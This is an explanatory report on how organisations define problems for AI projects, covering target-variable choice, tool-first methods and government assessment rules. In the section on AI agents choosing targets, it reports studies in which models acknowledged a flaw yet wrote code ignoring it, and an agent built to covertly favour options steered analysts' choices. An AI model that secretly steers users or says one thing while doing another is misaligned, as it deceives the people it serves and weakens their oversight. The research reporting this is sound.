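| Is this report an emergency? | Classification (sorting into categories) |
| How many hours will this job take? | Regression (predicting a number) |
| When will this boiler fail? | Survival analysis or forecasting |
| What groups of repeat callers are there? | Clustering (finding groups) |
| Is this invoice unusual? | Anomaly detection |
| Which action gives the best result? | Reinforcement learning (learning from feedback on actions) |

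The available data then rule out some tasks. Classification, for instance, needs past reports already marked as emergencies or not. Trabelsi and colleagues also want teams to keep several formulations open for longer. A company that wants to lose fewer customers could predict who will leave, predict when they will leave, group customers by behaviour or recommend what to offer them. Each of these needs different data. They also suggest writing down the chain of reasoning. In their example, the goal of cutting fraud losses by 20% becomes a decision to flag suspicious transactions, and then a classifier that must catch at least 80% of frauds and be right at least 85% of the time when it flags something. If the data turn out to be too weak, the team goes back to one of the recorded choices.

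These are illustrations that nobody has tested on real projects. Every row of the table also leads to a machine learning solution, although a contractor can plan plumbers' routes with ordinary scheduling software. A team that starts from the table skips the comparison with options that don't involve AI.

### A canvas for the early steps

Other researchers have tried to support the early steps with a *canvas*, a one-page form that a group fills in together. *DIP-AI* (Martins, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) proposes one with 28 fields in three parts. The business owner starts by describing the organisation, its difficulties and the people involved. A domain expert then joins in to describe the processes and rank the problems by how serious and urgent they are and whether they are getting worse. After that, a data scientist marks which problems are data tasks and judges whether AI could do them.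 This order gives the people who have the problem a say before the data scientist. However, the canvas is for projects that already intend to use AI, so it suits a tool-first project looking for a good problem better than it suits the housing association.

Martins and colleagues tested the canvas in one case study, after trying earlier versions with students and with professionals who applied it to past projects. Ten students worked with a Brazilian security company in January and February 2025. They began with one problem, found it carried too many risks and switched to another. The company now uses the resulting WhatsApp assistant, which spots potentially unsafe situations. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine students were positive about using the canvas again, but four said it took a lot of mental effort, and some said they would have struggled without the researcher there to explain it.

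This is very little evidence. No other team worked without the canvas, so nobody knows whether the students would have changed course anyway. The students also filled in the canvas themselves after meetings with the company, so the study hardly tested whether a business owner, a domain expert and a data scientist could complete it together.

### Choosing the target variable

A team that trains a model has to choose a target variable. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender that cares about creditworthiness may predict missed payments instead. A mistake in this choice is hard to spot later because the team will test the model against the same variable.

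*Problem Formulation and Fairness* reports a case that one of its researchers observed while working for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone who could get a loan. Because dealers had different rules, this came to mean someone a particular dealer would approve, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The data scientists advised the company to collect that information, and meanwhile everyone looked for a substitute.

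The team settled on credit scores. Market research suggested that people who scored above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. One common range, 476 to 525, included scores on both sides of the threshold. For people in that range the models did little better than chance, and free tax and housing data didn't help. The team considered buying better data but couldn't tell whether it was worth the price without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

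Each substitution was reasonable given the one before. But a business analyst eventually blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and the explanation no longer mentioned the dealers. The project was problem-first, since it began with a business problem, yet it moved away from its original objective. Passi and Barocas are mainly concerned with fairness. Matching applicants to dealers who might accept them treats them very differently from sorting them into good and bad leads, and nobody at CarCorp set out to choose between the two policies.

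A badly chosen target can do more damage when the model predicts it well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients because Black patients have worse access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so a check on its accuracy would have found little wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the figures come from one algorithm at one medical centre,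 although Obermeyer and colleagues regard the use of costs as typical of the industry.

### How data scientists choose

In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target, the outcome a model is meant to predict. Most started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough (*bricolage*), rather than starting with a concept and finding a way to measure it. They considered whether the target captured what they cared about, whether a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would work elsewhere and what resources it would need.

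One data scientist wanted to predict complications of diabetes. The first choice was heart disease, but it proved hard to predict, so the team switched to kidney function. This was easier partly because the model's input data were closely related to the team's definition of kidney disease. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said that a model for use in a clinic would deserve more caution. Another data scientist was building a tool to mark school essays from one to six and adopted the accuracy measure that other researchers used. The most accurate model by that measure never gave a six, which infuriated students who had rewritten their essays dozens of times to get one. The team switched to a measure that left some chance of full marks.

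Several participants set firm minimums for accuracy but were flexible about whether the prediction target measured the right thing. One wouldn't proceed unless a model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Nobody had an equivalent number for how well the target matched the problem, which takes several kinds of evidence to judge. When time is short, accuracy is likely to take priority because it has a number. Only one participant described stopping a project because of a flaw that no adjustment could fix. The model predicted coeliac disease test results quite accurately, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

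Guerdan and colleagues don't want top-down planning to replace this way of working, because working this way also produces good ideas that nobody would have planned. They recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is. The interviews do suggest that the nine steps are better as a list of what a team should be able to account for at the end than as a description of the order in which it will work. A team that changes its target halfway through should check that the new one still serves the objective.

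### When an AI agent chooses the target

Analysts increasingly ask AI agents to write the code for a model, and the agent may also choose what the model predicts. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk models for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In each case, past decisions had affected the recorded results.

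In an invented example from the repairs line, staff rushed to 90 of 100 leaks near electrical wiring, and 2 of those 90 caused damage. The other 10 had to wait, and 4 of them caused damage. A model trained on all 100 cases will learn a damage rate of 6% and rate such leaks as fairly safe. But the association wants to know how often these leaks cause damage if nobody goes, and the best estimate of that is 4 in 10. To get that estimate, the team has to train the model only on leaks that waited, or correct for the effect of the urgent visits in another way. It must also assume that the two groups were otherwise alike. If staff left the milder-looking leaks until later, even 4 in 10 is too low.

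Without guidance, the six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August 2026 never handled this correctly for child welfare or healthcare, and did so 20% of the time for job training. Five newer models, tested in September, were right 23% of the time for child welfare, 2% for healthcare and 78% for job training. In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the difficulty but wrote code that ignored it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, both groups were right 99–100% of the time. The newer models needed much less help. They were right in 1,345 of 1,350 answers when the prompt described in ordinary language how decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions.

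Zhang and Coston's study is the nearest thing to direct evidence that writing a specification down changes what gets built. It covers one kind of error, its child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and Zhang and Coston assessed the code without running it. But the information that helped the newer models was what a team learns in the early steps about how the work is done and what the prediction is for.

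People might not correct the choices an AI agent makes. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 analysts an agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options at each decision, with the favoured option picked by coin flip. One decision, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to judge a farming programme by crop yield per hectare or by yield for the money spent. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the agent, though the result does not favour its product. In a separate experiment, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially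 in the measures they chose. An organisation that lets an agent choose the measure may therefore get one that nobody there decided on and that would have been different in another run.

### Instructions and test cases for language models

An organisation that uses a ready-made language model usually doesn't train the model, so it has no target variable to choose. Instead, it writes instructions and collects test cases, which are sample inputs with a description of an acceptable response. If the housing association did want a chatbot, the instructions might tell it to give the date in the contractor's diary, to say so when there isn't one, and to hand the conversation to a person when something is dangerous. The test cases might be 200 past calls, with notes by experienced call handlers on what a good answer would contain.

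The association can try the chatbot without thousands of labelled examples to train it on. But it can also skip thinking about what it wants the chatbot to do. A data scientist who has to name a column in a table must at least decide what to predict, whereas anyone can type "help tenants with their repairs" and get something that seems to work.

The substitutions that went wrong at CarCorp can happen here too. If the association counts a call as settled when the tenant doesn't ring back within a week, it will count tenants who have given up as successes for the chatbot. If the test cases come only from recorded calls, they leave out people who never got through. Someone who knows the work should choose the cases with the objective in mind and add rare but serious ones.

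The number of test cases also matters. If the chatbot handles all 50 test calls about gas correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of faultless trials). To be reasonably confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, the association would need about 300 realistic test calls about gas without a mistake. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

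## How people find uses by starting from the tool

Turning a complaint into a specification only works if somebody has complained, and people stop mentioning awkward arrangements once they get used to them. A clerk who has copied addresses from paper forms for ten years may think of this as part of the job until she sees software that does it. A project that begins by asking staff about their problems could easily miss this task, and that is the best reason for sometimes beginning with the tool.

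### Needs that people notice only when they see an answer

Suppose an employee browsing a trade show stops at a booth selling payroll software. She realises that her firm has a payroll problem she had not noticed, and that this product might solve it. Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, call this combination of problem and product a *need–solution pair*. Nobody had described the problem beforehand, but she can now describe it as the difference between the old arrangement and the new one.

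Von Hippel and von Krogh picture two landscapes. Each point on the first is a need, with its height showing the benefit of meeting it, and each point on the second is a solution, with its height showing the cost. A need and a solution form a *viable* pair if the benefit is at least as great as the cost. For a thirsty person, tap water is a viable solution, but a trip to a mountain spring probably isn't, even if the water tastes better. People usually pick a need, write it down as the problem and search the second landscape for a solution. Someone who comes across a ready-made pair only has to check whether it is viable, and so avoids formulating the problem and most of the searching.

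They also argue that a stated problem narrows the search. A firm that asks for a cheaper way to make chemical X will hear about ways to do that, but if it asks its engineers to reconsider the whole production process, one of them may find a process that doesn't need X. Von Hippel had earlier studied two new factory machines that an outside firm built to a fixed specification. Both failed repeatedly in use, most often because the specification left out facts about the factory.

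These two examples are arguments against stating a problem too narrowly or refusing to revise it, and a problem-first team can avoid both mistakes. The trade show is a better argument for starting from the tool, because the employee there had no problem to restate. The best-known real example is less clear. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker roll a heavy machine along on a wheeled skid. He went back to work and put casters on a suitcase, inventing rolling luggage. But his suitcases were heavy before he saw the skid, so he already had a problem, although he hadn't put it into words.

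Von Hippel and von Krogh expect their approach to work best where needs are complex and many different pairings of need and solution could be valuable. Where the law, the technology or a deadline leaves few possibilities, they think stating the problem first may be the most efficient way to focus the search. They admit that they have only illustrative examples, and suggest that researchers could test the idea by listing the changes a department has made and tracing each one back to see whether anyone had stated a problem first. Studies that start from a list of problems will miss any change that was made without one being stated.

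Stock-Homburg, Gillert and von Hippel (2020), in *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals*, later presented evidence that ordinary people find solutions in this way. Households are a favourable case, because the person who sees the product usually also has the need and the money. In an organisation, these may be three different people. Felin and Zenger (2016), in *Strategy, Problems, and a Theory for the Firm*, replied to von Hippel and von Krogh by defending the view that a firm needs a theory to guide it towards value. The employee at the trade show would probably also need a theory, at least to decide which booths to visit.

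### The laser and other famous examples

Theodore Maiman demonstrated the first working laser in California in May 1960, and his assistant Irnee D'Haenens joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now read barcodes, carry internet traffic along glass fibres, cut steel and correct eyesight. This story appeals to people who defend tool-first projects, because a manager who had insisted on naming a problem first might have stopped the work in 1960.

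Despite the joke, some possible uses for the laser were known before anyone had built one. The physicist Gordon Gould listed several in the notebook where he sketched his own laser design in 1957, and two years later the US Defense Department gave his employer about $1 million to develop it. Two American inventors had patented the barcode in 1952 but had no good way of reading one, a problem that lasers later solved.

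Even if the joke were accurate, one success would prove little. Suppose 200 inventions start without a use and two of them become as important as the laser. We would probably hear about those two and little about the other 198. To judge whether starting without a use works well, we would need the success rate among all 200 and the rate among inventions that started from a problem. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, illustrates von Hippel and von Krogh's idea with Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after picking burrs out of his dog's fur in 1948. Velcro is a second success, but we still have no failures to compare with it and the laser.

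Thousands of organisations also had decades to find uses for the laser, and many of those uses solved problems they already had. A society can gain from a new tool even if most of those who try it get nothing, but each organisation pays for its own trial. The laser's history is therefore a better argument for funding research than for telling a licensing office to buy AI.

### Matchmaking

In 1999 the design researchers Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill proposed *matchmaking*, a method in which designers begin with a technology and look for the people it would help most. CMU UXA's *Design of AI Products Diving into the Matchmaking Process*, a former student's account of a Carnegie Mellon University course that teaches the method, lists four steps, which cover the characteristics of the technology, the work activities it could support, example sites and the character of the domain.

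Suppose a company has built a system that reads forms and wants to find customers. It first lists what the system can do in words that a customer would understand, such as that it notices missing information within seconds but overlooks about one gap in twenty. The company then lists activities that need this ability, such as checking licence applications or making sure that a patient's file is complete before an operation. Next it visits a place where people do each activity. A missed gap at the licensing office means that an applicant makes a second trip, as he would have done without the system, but at the hospital it may mean that a surgeon doesn't know about an allergy. Finally, the company works out what the promising places have in common, in this case many similar forms and mistakes that do little harm, and looks for more places like them. To find customers it might not think of otherwise,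 it can go through a standard list of occupations and check whether anyone in each does the activity.

Matchmaking suits a developer better than a deployer. *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts* (Yildirim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI teams usually work in a single field because their data come from a particular set of users. The company with the form reader can decide that the hospital is a poor match and sell to someone else. The hospital can look only for other uses of its own. If it finds none, it should not buy the system, but people who started from the tool may be reluctant to make that decision.

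### Lists of what AI can do

To help designers think of better uses, Yildirim and colleagues collected 40 AI features from existing products in 14 fields, including spam filters, invoice processing and smartwatches that recognise a workout. They grouped what these features do into eight general abilities, which they put on slides. Ten human–computer interaction students thought up features for a ride-hailing service before seeing the slides and for a holiday-rental service afterwards.

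With the slides, the students used a wider range of AI abilities, but their ideas were no easier to build. The researchers judged that most would take a lot of work and bring little benefit. They partly blamed the briefing, which listed users' difficulties at each stage of a journey or a stay. Several students proposed predicting which customers would cancel because cancellations were on the list, although these are too uncertain to predict well. Yildirim and colleagues concluded that starting from users' needs works badly when the solution has to use AI, because AI won't help with most needs. This is a fair criticism of the students' task, but it applies less to problem-first work, where a team could deal with cancellations without AI, for example by charging a fee.

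After the disappointing pilot, the researchers went back to their 40 examples and noticed that 25 were useful even with moderate accuracy, which they defined as below about 90%. A step counter only has to be accurate enough to compare one day with another. A voicemail transcript with a mistake in every sentence is still better than no transcript. Google's training for product teams compares AI to "an island of drunk people", who can do a lot of work quickly as long as some mistakes are acceptable. The students, however, had mostly chosen difficult tasks that required an almost perfect system.

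The researchers used this observation in two workshops on intensive care, described in *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024). The team of 22 included doctors, nurses, data scientists and designers, with data from 39 intensive care units. In the first workshop, clinicians recalled difficulties in their work and the group looked for AI solutions. In the second, the group also had examples of AI that is useful despite moderate accuracy, and the clinicians considered where their work could use something similar. The second workshop produced many more ideas that were both easy to build and useful to clinicians.

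This is the best evidence here for mixing the two starting points, but it is limited. The same team ran both workshops in the same order, so the people in the second had already practised, and they assessed their own ideas. Afterwards it was unclear whether the data could support the ideas, so the team held another workshop on 12 of them. The one idea they took as far as sketches was a tool to predict which patients are ready to be assessed for coming off a ventilator, and 11 clinicians thought it would be valuable. A trial with 515 startups comes closer to measuring results.

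Lists of AI abilities can also mislead if AI doesn't really have those abilities. Wang and colleagues asked 26 practitioners to design around the ability to infer what someone is thinking from how they behave, though researchers still dispute whether AI can do this. Their designs needed more than current methods of building AI could deliver.

Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025), in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, had a similar difficulty with large language models and other models that developers train in advance for many tasks. They first built prototypes for tasks they assumed the models could do, such as scanning CVs, sorting messages, tidying up references and giving feedback on posters. All the prototypes failed, and most created more work than they saved. The researchers couldn't tell whether they had written bad instructions or asked too much of the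 models.

Park and colleagues then analysed 85 applications that researchers had built and published, to see what others had succeeded in getting these models to do. The applications contained 294 specific uses of a model's abilities. About 69% involved understanding material, such as summarising or searching it, while 22% involved generating something new. People who think of generative AI mainly as a way of producing text may therefore overlook many of its uses. None of the applications needed near-perfect accuracy. Park and colleagues chose research applications because they distrusted commercial ones, which investors were subsidising. But researchers rarely ask whether an application is worth what it costs to run, so the list is a better guide to what models can do than to which uses would make money.

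### Putting problems and abilities in one table

*Developing Purposeful AI Use Cases* describes a method that starts from both sides at once, for fields in which the uses of AI are not obvious. Its example is project management, where every project is different and data are scarce. The method has five steps, which teams can repeat:

1. The organisation gathers information about its technology, data, structure, field of work and outside environment, including regulation.
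2. It lists the problems in its work and, separately, the AI solutions that exist, whether or not they match a problem.
3. It restates both in more general terms. A budget overrun on one project becomes a difficulty in estimating budgets, for instance.
4. It sorts the problems and solutions into a table. The columns are areas of work and the rows are seven functions of AI: perceiving, picking out features, reasoning, predicting, deciding, generating and acting.
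5. It works out what it would need in order to put the chosen uses into practice.

Part of the table for the housing association might look like this:

| AI function | Taking reports | Booking plumbers | Paying the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | *Solution only:* software that turns calls into text | | |
| Predicting | | *Both:* jobs overrun; software that estimates how long a job will take | |
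| Deciding | | | *Problem only:* staff disagree about which invoices to dispute |

If a cell contains both a problem and a solution, the association checks whether they fit and what the use would be worth. If it contains only a problem, the association looks harder for a solution or considers building one. If it contains only a solution, the association asks whether it has overlooked a problem or could improve work that nobody complains about. Need–solution pairs turn up in this third case. Once staff see that software can turn calls into text, they may realise that plumbers arrive without knowing what the tenant said. An organisation that listed only its problems would have missed this one.

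The method is sensible, but nobody had applied it in a real organisation when the paper came out. The researchers developed it from 14 interviews, using the last four mainly to evaluate it. One interviewee warned that different managers might put the same problem in different rows. The method also focuses on solutions in which AI does the core of the task, with little coverage of ordinary rule-based software. The housing association would therefore have left out the text messages, which saved the most time. A row for solutions without AI would be easy to add.

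### What general-purpose models change

When a team had to collect data and train a model for each task, trying out a use was expensive, so it made sense to be sure of the problem first. Park and colleagues point out that a team can now test an idea on a ready-made model.

A trial is generally worth running if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and that one is worth £40,000. If each trial costs £5,000, twenty trials cost £100,000 and the team loses £60,000. If a ready-made model reduces the cost of a trial to £500, the same twenty trials cost £10,000 and the team gains £30,000, even though the ideas are no better. Running the system afterwards can still be expensive. Park and colleagues cite an estimate that using these models for web search costs 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary search.

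General-purpose models also have abilities that their developers didn't plan. Some models designed for translation turned out to be able to write computer code from a description. Users also find uses that a product's makers didn't plan. Phone makers noticed that people were using their phones to photograph themselves, and only then put a second camera on the front. Governments that give a whole workforce an AI assistant are partly relying on staff to make discoveries like this.

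*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching what people do, because they often can't say in advance what they would use. It adds that some of the most original product ideas come from people whose needs are so extreme that nothing on the market works for them. An organisation with twenty licences for a new tool might therefore learn more by giving them to the people with the worst unsolved problems than to the most eager volunteers.

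What AI can do also changes quickly. Park and colleagues' prototypes failed at sorting messages and tidying up references, which are routine tasks for current models. A team that sensibly rejected AI solutions two years ago may now be wrong, and it won't find out unless it checks again. It would notice the change if it started from the tool again each time a better model came out, or if it kept a list of rejected uses, with a few dozen test cases for each, and ran them on every new model. The list takes less work and keeps the team focused on its problems, but it contains only uses that somebody has already thought of.

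### Obvious uses and missing measures

People's first ideas for using a new tool tend to resemble uses they have already seen. Of Park and colleagues' 85 applications, 47 were for leisure or education, and none were for finance, government, manufacturing or transport. Almost all helped one person make one thing. Once the researchers noticed this, they quickly thought of more than 100 uses in which a model would adapt one thing for many people, such as a CV for each job application. The gaps may partly reflect which organisations researchers work with, but the researchers could have built the other applications.

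Examples can make the clustering worse. De Freitas and colleagues report that when designers in a contest can see the leading entries, the average quality rises and originality falls. Asking a language model for ideas has a similar effect, because its suggestions cluster around typical ones and reading them makes it harder for people to think of their own. Slides full of successful AI products may therefore give a team many decent ideas but fewer exceptional ones. This matters because one exceptional idea can be worth more than dozens of average ones, though it matters less to an office that would be happy with a decent idea.

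Obvious uses take money and attention away from more valuable ones. If the housing association's staff find that an assistant writes good emails, they will ask for training in using it for emails. Managers will have a success to report, but tenants will still have to ring to find out when the plumber is coming.

People may also judge a use poorly once they have found it. Von Hippel and von Krogh's employee compares the payroll software with her firm's present system. The software may well be better than that system and still be a poor choice, as the chatbot was for the housing association. Someone who has come across a solution has little reason to look for a third option, especially if a seller showed it to her.

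A tool-first team also often has no measure for deciding when to stop. The calculation about twenty ideas holds only if the team can tell which one worked. If it can't, it might keep the good idea and four of the nineteen bad ones because staff enjoy using them. If each of those four costs £10,000 to run, the £30,000 gain becomes a £10,000 loss. Cheap trials make this mistake more likely, because people feel less need to set a target for a £500 trial.

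The team can at least limit the whole search, for example to six weeks and £5,000, and require a baseline before it spends more on any one use. Getting a baseline is hard because nobody knows in advance which tasks will matter and so which ones to time. The organisation can get around this by giving the tool first to half the teams, chosen at random. The other teams then provide a comparison for whatever uses turn up, as long as the organisation already keeps records of the work or times a sample of it in both groups.

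## How governments define problems for AI projects

Public bodies have to account for their spending, so officials must often write down why they want an AI system before they use it. These documents provide a dated record, which small private projects tend to lack. Governments differ in which systems require these documents, how early officials must write them, and whether officials must consider doing the work without AI.

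| | Systems covered | When officials write | Option without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | At the start of design, and again before launch | Officials say whether they considered one |
| UK | All AI projects, mostly as guidance | Before choosing AI, and in any business case | Officials should consider simpler technology |
| US | "High-impact" systems | Before deployment, with pilots exempt | Officials compare the system with the existing process |
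| EU | High-risk systems | Before first use | Officials need not consider one |

### What officials have to write

Canada asks the most probing questions. A federal department that wants software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone gets a benefit, has to complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire. It should do this when design begins and again before the system goes live, and then publish the final results. The questions appear in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Officials describe their clients' needs and how they identified those needs. They give their performance targets, how well they meet them now and how they expect the system to change their performance. They also say whether they considered non-automated alternatives and what would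 happen if they didn't deploy the system.

A department that answers these questions carefully has stated a problem, an objective and a baseline. But it can also indicate that its project is tool-first, because the motives it can tick include "Use innovative approaches". It can still receive a score if it answers "no" to the question about alternatives.

The score determines which safeguards the department needs. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for safeguards can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in the third of four levels, "high impact". The reduction brings it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is "moderate impact". The group of questions that includes the reasons for automation is worth at most 22 of the 169 points. Officials who don't know an answer are supposed to choose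 the lowest-scoring option, so a project can get a lower risk score because they don't know about a risk.

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) comes closer to the slogan of starting with the problem. Officials must choose uses according to business and user needs, "not what the technology can do". They should concentrate on uses that only AI can handle or where AI has a large advantage over existing techniques. They should also do early research with the people who do the work, to find out whether AI is suitable and to establish a baseline. In newer wording, the government asks officials to be open to AI but always to consider whether a simpler technology would do.

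How much UK officials have to write about a project depends on its cost. An assurance board must review digital spending above £100,000 on anything public-facing, or £1 million on anything else. A project approaching £10 million typically needs a full business case that compares several options with carrying on as before, as set out in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising spending. A public chatbot that costs £80,000 falls below these limits, though its department may set lower ones.

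Central departments must also publish a record of many of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template has fields for the tool's benefits, the previous process and the alternatives the department considered. However, departments generally publish the record once a tool is in trial or in use, when they have an incentive to describe their choice as careful.

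In the US, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must state the AI's intended purpose and its expected benefit over existing processes, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, and estimate costs and savings. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

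These are useful things to write, but agencies usually write them after they have bought or built the system. The licensing office could pass this test by showing that a form-reading system beats its clerks, without asking whether a better form would beat both. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, went a little further by requiring an agency that couldn't put a number on the benefits to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies. M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The exemption makes experimenting easier, but it removes the requirement to write down a purpose at the stage when doing so would be most useful.

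OMB's memorandum M-25-21 is mainly about speeding up AI adoption. OMB told agencies to "lean forward" on AI and gave the larger ones 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to its use. The strategy must list the agency's most important current and planned uses of AI, but does not have to list its most important problems.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must document its intended purpose before putting it on the market. Article 27 requires a public body that wants to use such a system to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The body must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system may affect and how it could harm them. It doesn't have to say what was wrong with the old process. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed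 postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

### What inventories and auditors show

US agencies have to list their AI uses every year, so in principle anyone can check what they wanted from each one, but the lists have been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined inventories from 20 agencies covering about 1,200 current and planned uses in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Only five of the agencies had given complete information about every use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

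For the next round, OMB decided that it was impractical for agencies to report every use of common commercial products. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to certify such uses on a form, and required separate entries only for high-impact ones. This saves a lot of pointless paperwork, but an agency that gives every employee an AI assistant may now have less to explain than one that builds a model to sort a single queue.

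Britain's National Audit Office accepts tool-first projects more readily than the Playbook does. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies, treats both starting from a pressing problem and exploring what AI might make possible as valid approaches. An organisation that starts from a problem must understand the need before it chooses a solution. For exploratory projects, the National Audit Office considers it a "major flaw" to apply the value-for-money tests that suit established technology, because experiments take longer and fail more often. It suggests that committees ask whether the organisation has found a clear strategic use for AI after experimenting with it, so the tool can come before the problem.

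The check depends on officials knowing what AI is good at. In *GDS's user research on AI in government* (2025), the Government Digital Service warns that someone with a partial understanding may think AI suits most uses, or may worry about the risks and block it altogether. The National Audit Office adds that leaders who aren't specialists usually decide funding and scope, while suppliers know far more than they do.

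### Who decides that an agency wants AI

Whoever is running the project uses the official forms after someone has already proposed using AI. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people with the power to make decisions about AI in public agencies. Their choices depended on other people in the agency, on the courts and contractors whose demands they had to meet, and on what they assumed about the communities they served. Legal, technical and social obstacles discouraged them from involving more people. They felt that frontline staff and the public knew too little about AI to take part easily, and they wanted practical help with this.

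In the licensing office, the clerk who knows why applicants skip question seven would not be at the meeting where managers approve the form reader. The managers may then describe the wrong problem in the paperwork, even if they fill it in honestly.

Kawakami and colleagues tried to provide the practical help in *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024). They designed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four US agencies and three advocacy groups. It contains questions for a group to discuss before an agency decides whether to go ahead with a proposed system. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, the social and legal issues, the limits of the data and the model, and how the agency would govern the system. The discussion comes earlier than the US assessment and includes people who would never see the Canadian questionnaire. However,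 the study was about designing the guidebook and didn't test whether agencies that use it drop more bad proposals.

### A task that researchers chose by watching staff

A project at Colorado's labour department, which decides who gets unemployment benefit, involved frontline staff early and had an unusually careful trial. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them questions, and the exchange can take weeks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts the questions. The partners had set out to build generative AI, and chose Colorado partly because its secure computers could run the models, so the project was tool-first overall. But they picked the task by sitting with adjudicators, who found writing questions tedious and kept their own spreadsheets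 of old ones to copy from.

Eight adjudicators then wrote questions for a sample of 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Most claims went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six of the department's quality reviewers and managers compared the drafts in pairs without knowing which ones had been written with the tool.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved them an average of only four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. The tool sped up some cases that were already quick, but on complicated ones, editing used up the time the adjudicators had saved. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they might have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it.

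An agency that compared the tool only with its old records could have reported a success, and M-25-21's comparison with "existing agency processes" would allow that. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions staff had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, had no backlog to clear, and may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

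Magesh and colleagues still expect the tool to help during a surge in claims, when the department relies on inexperienced staff. They had to use a small model that could run inside the department's own system, so a stronger model might do better.

### A fraud model that began with a stated problem

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began with a problem that auditors had already measured. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover costs before their first payment. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the National Audit Office reported in 2020 that the online application service was vulnerable to fraud. The auditors put suspected false claims in the first year and a half at 100,000, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP responded with several new controls,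 including a machine-learning model, introduced in 2021, that picks out risky requests for an employee to approve or decline.

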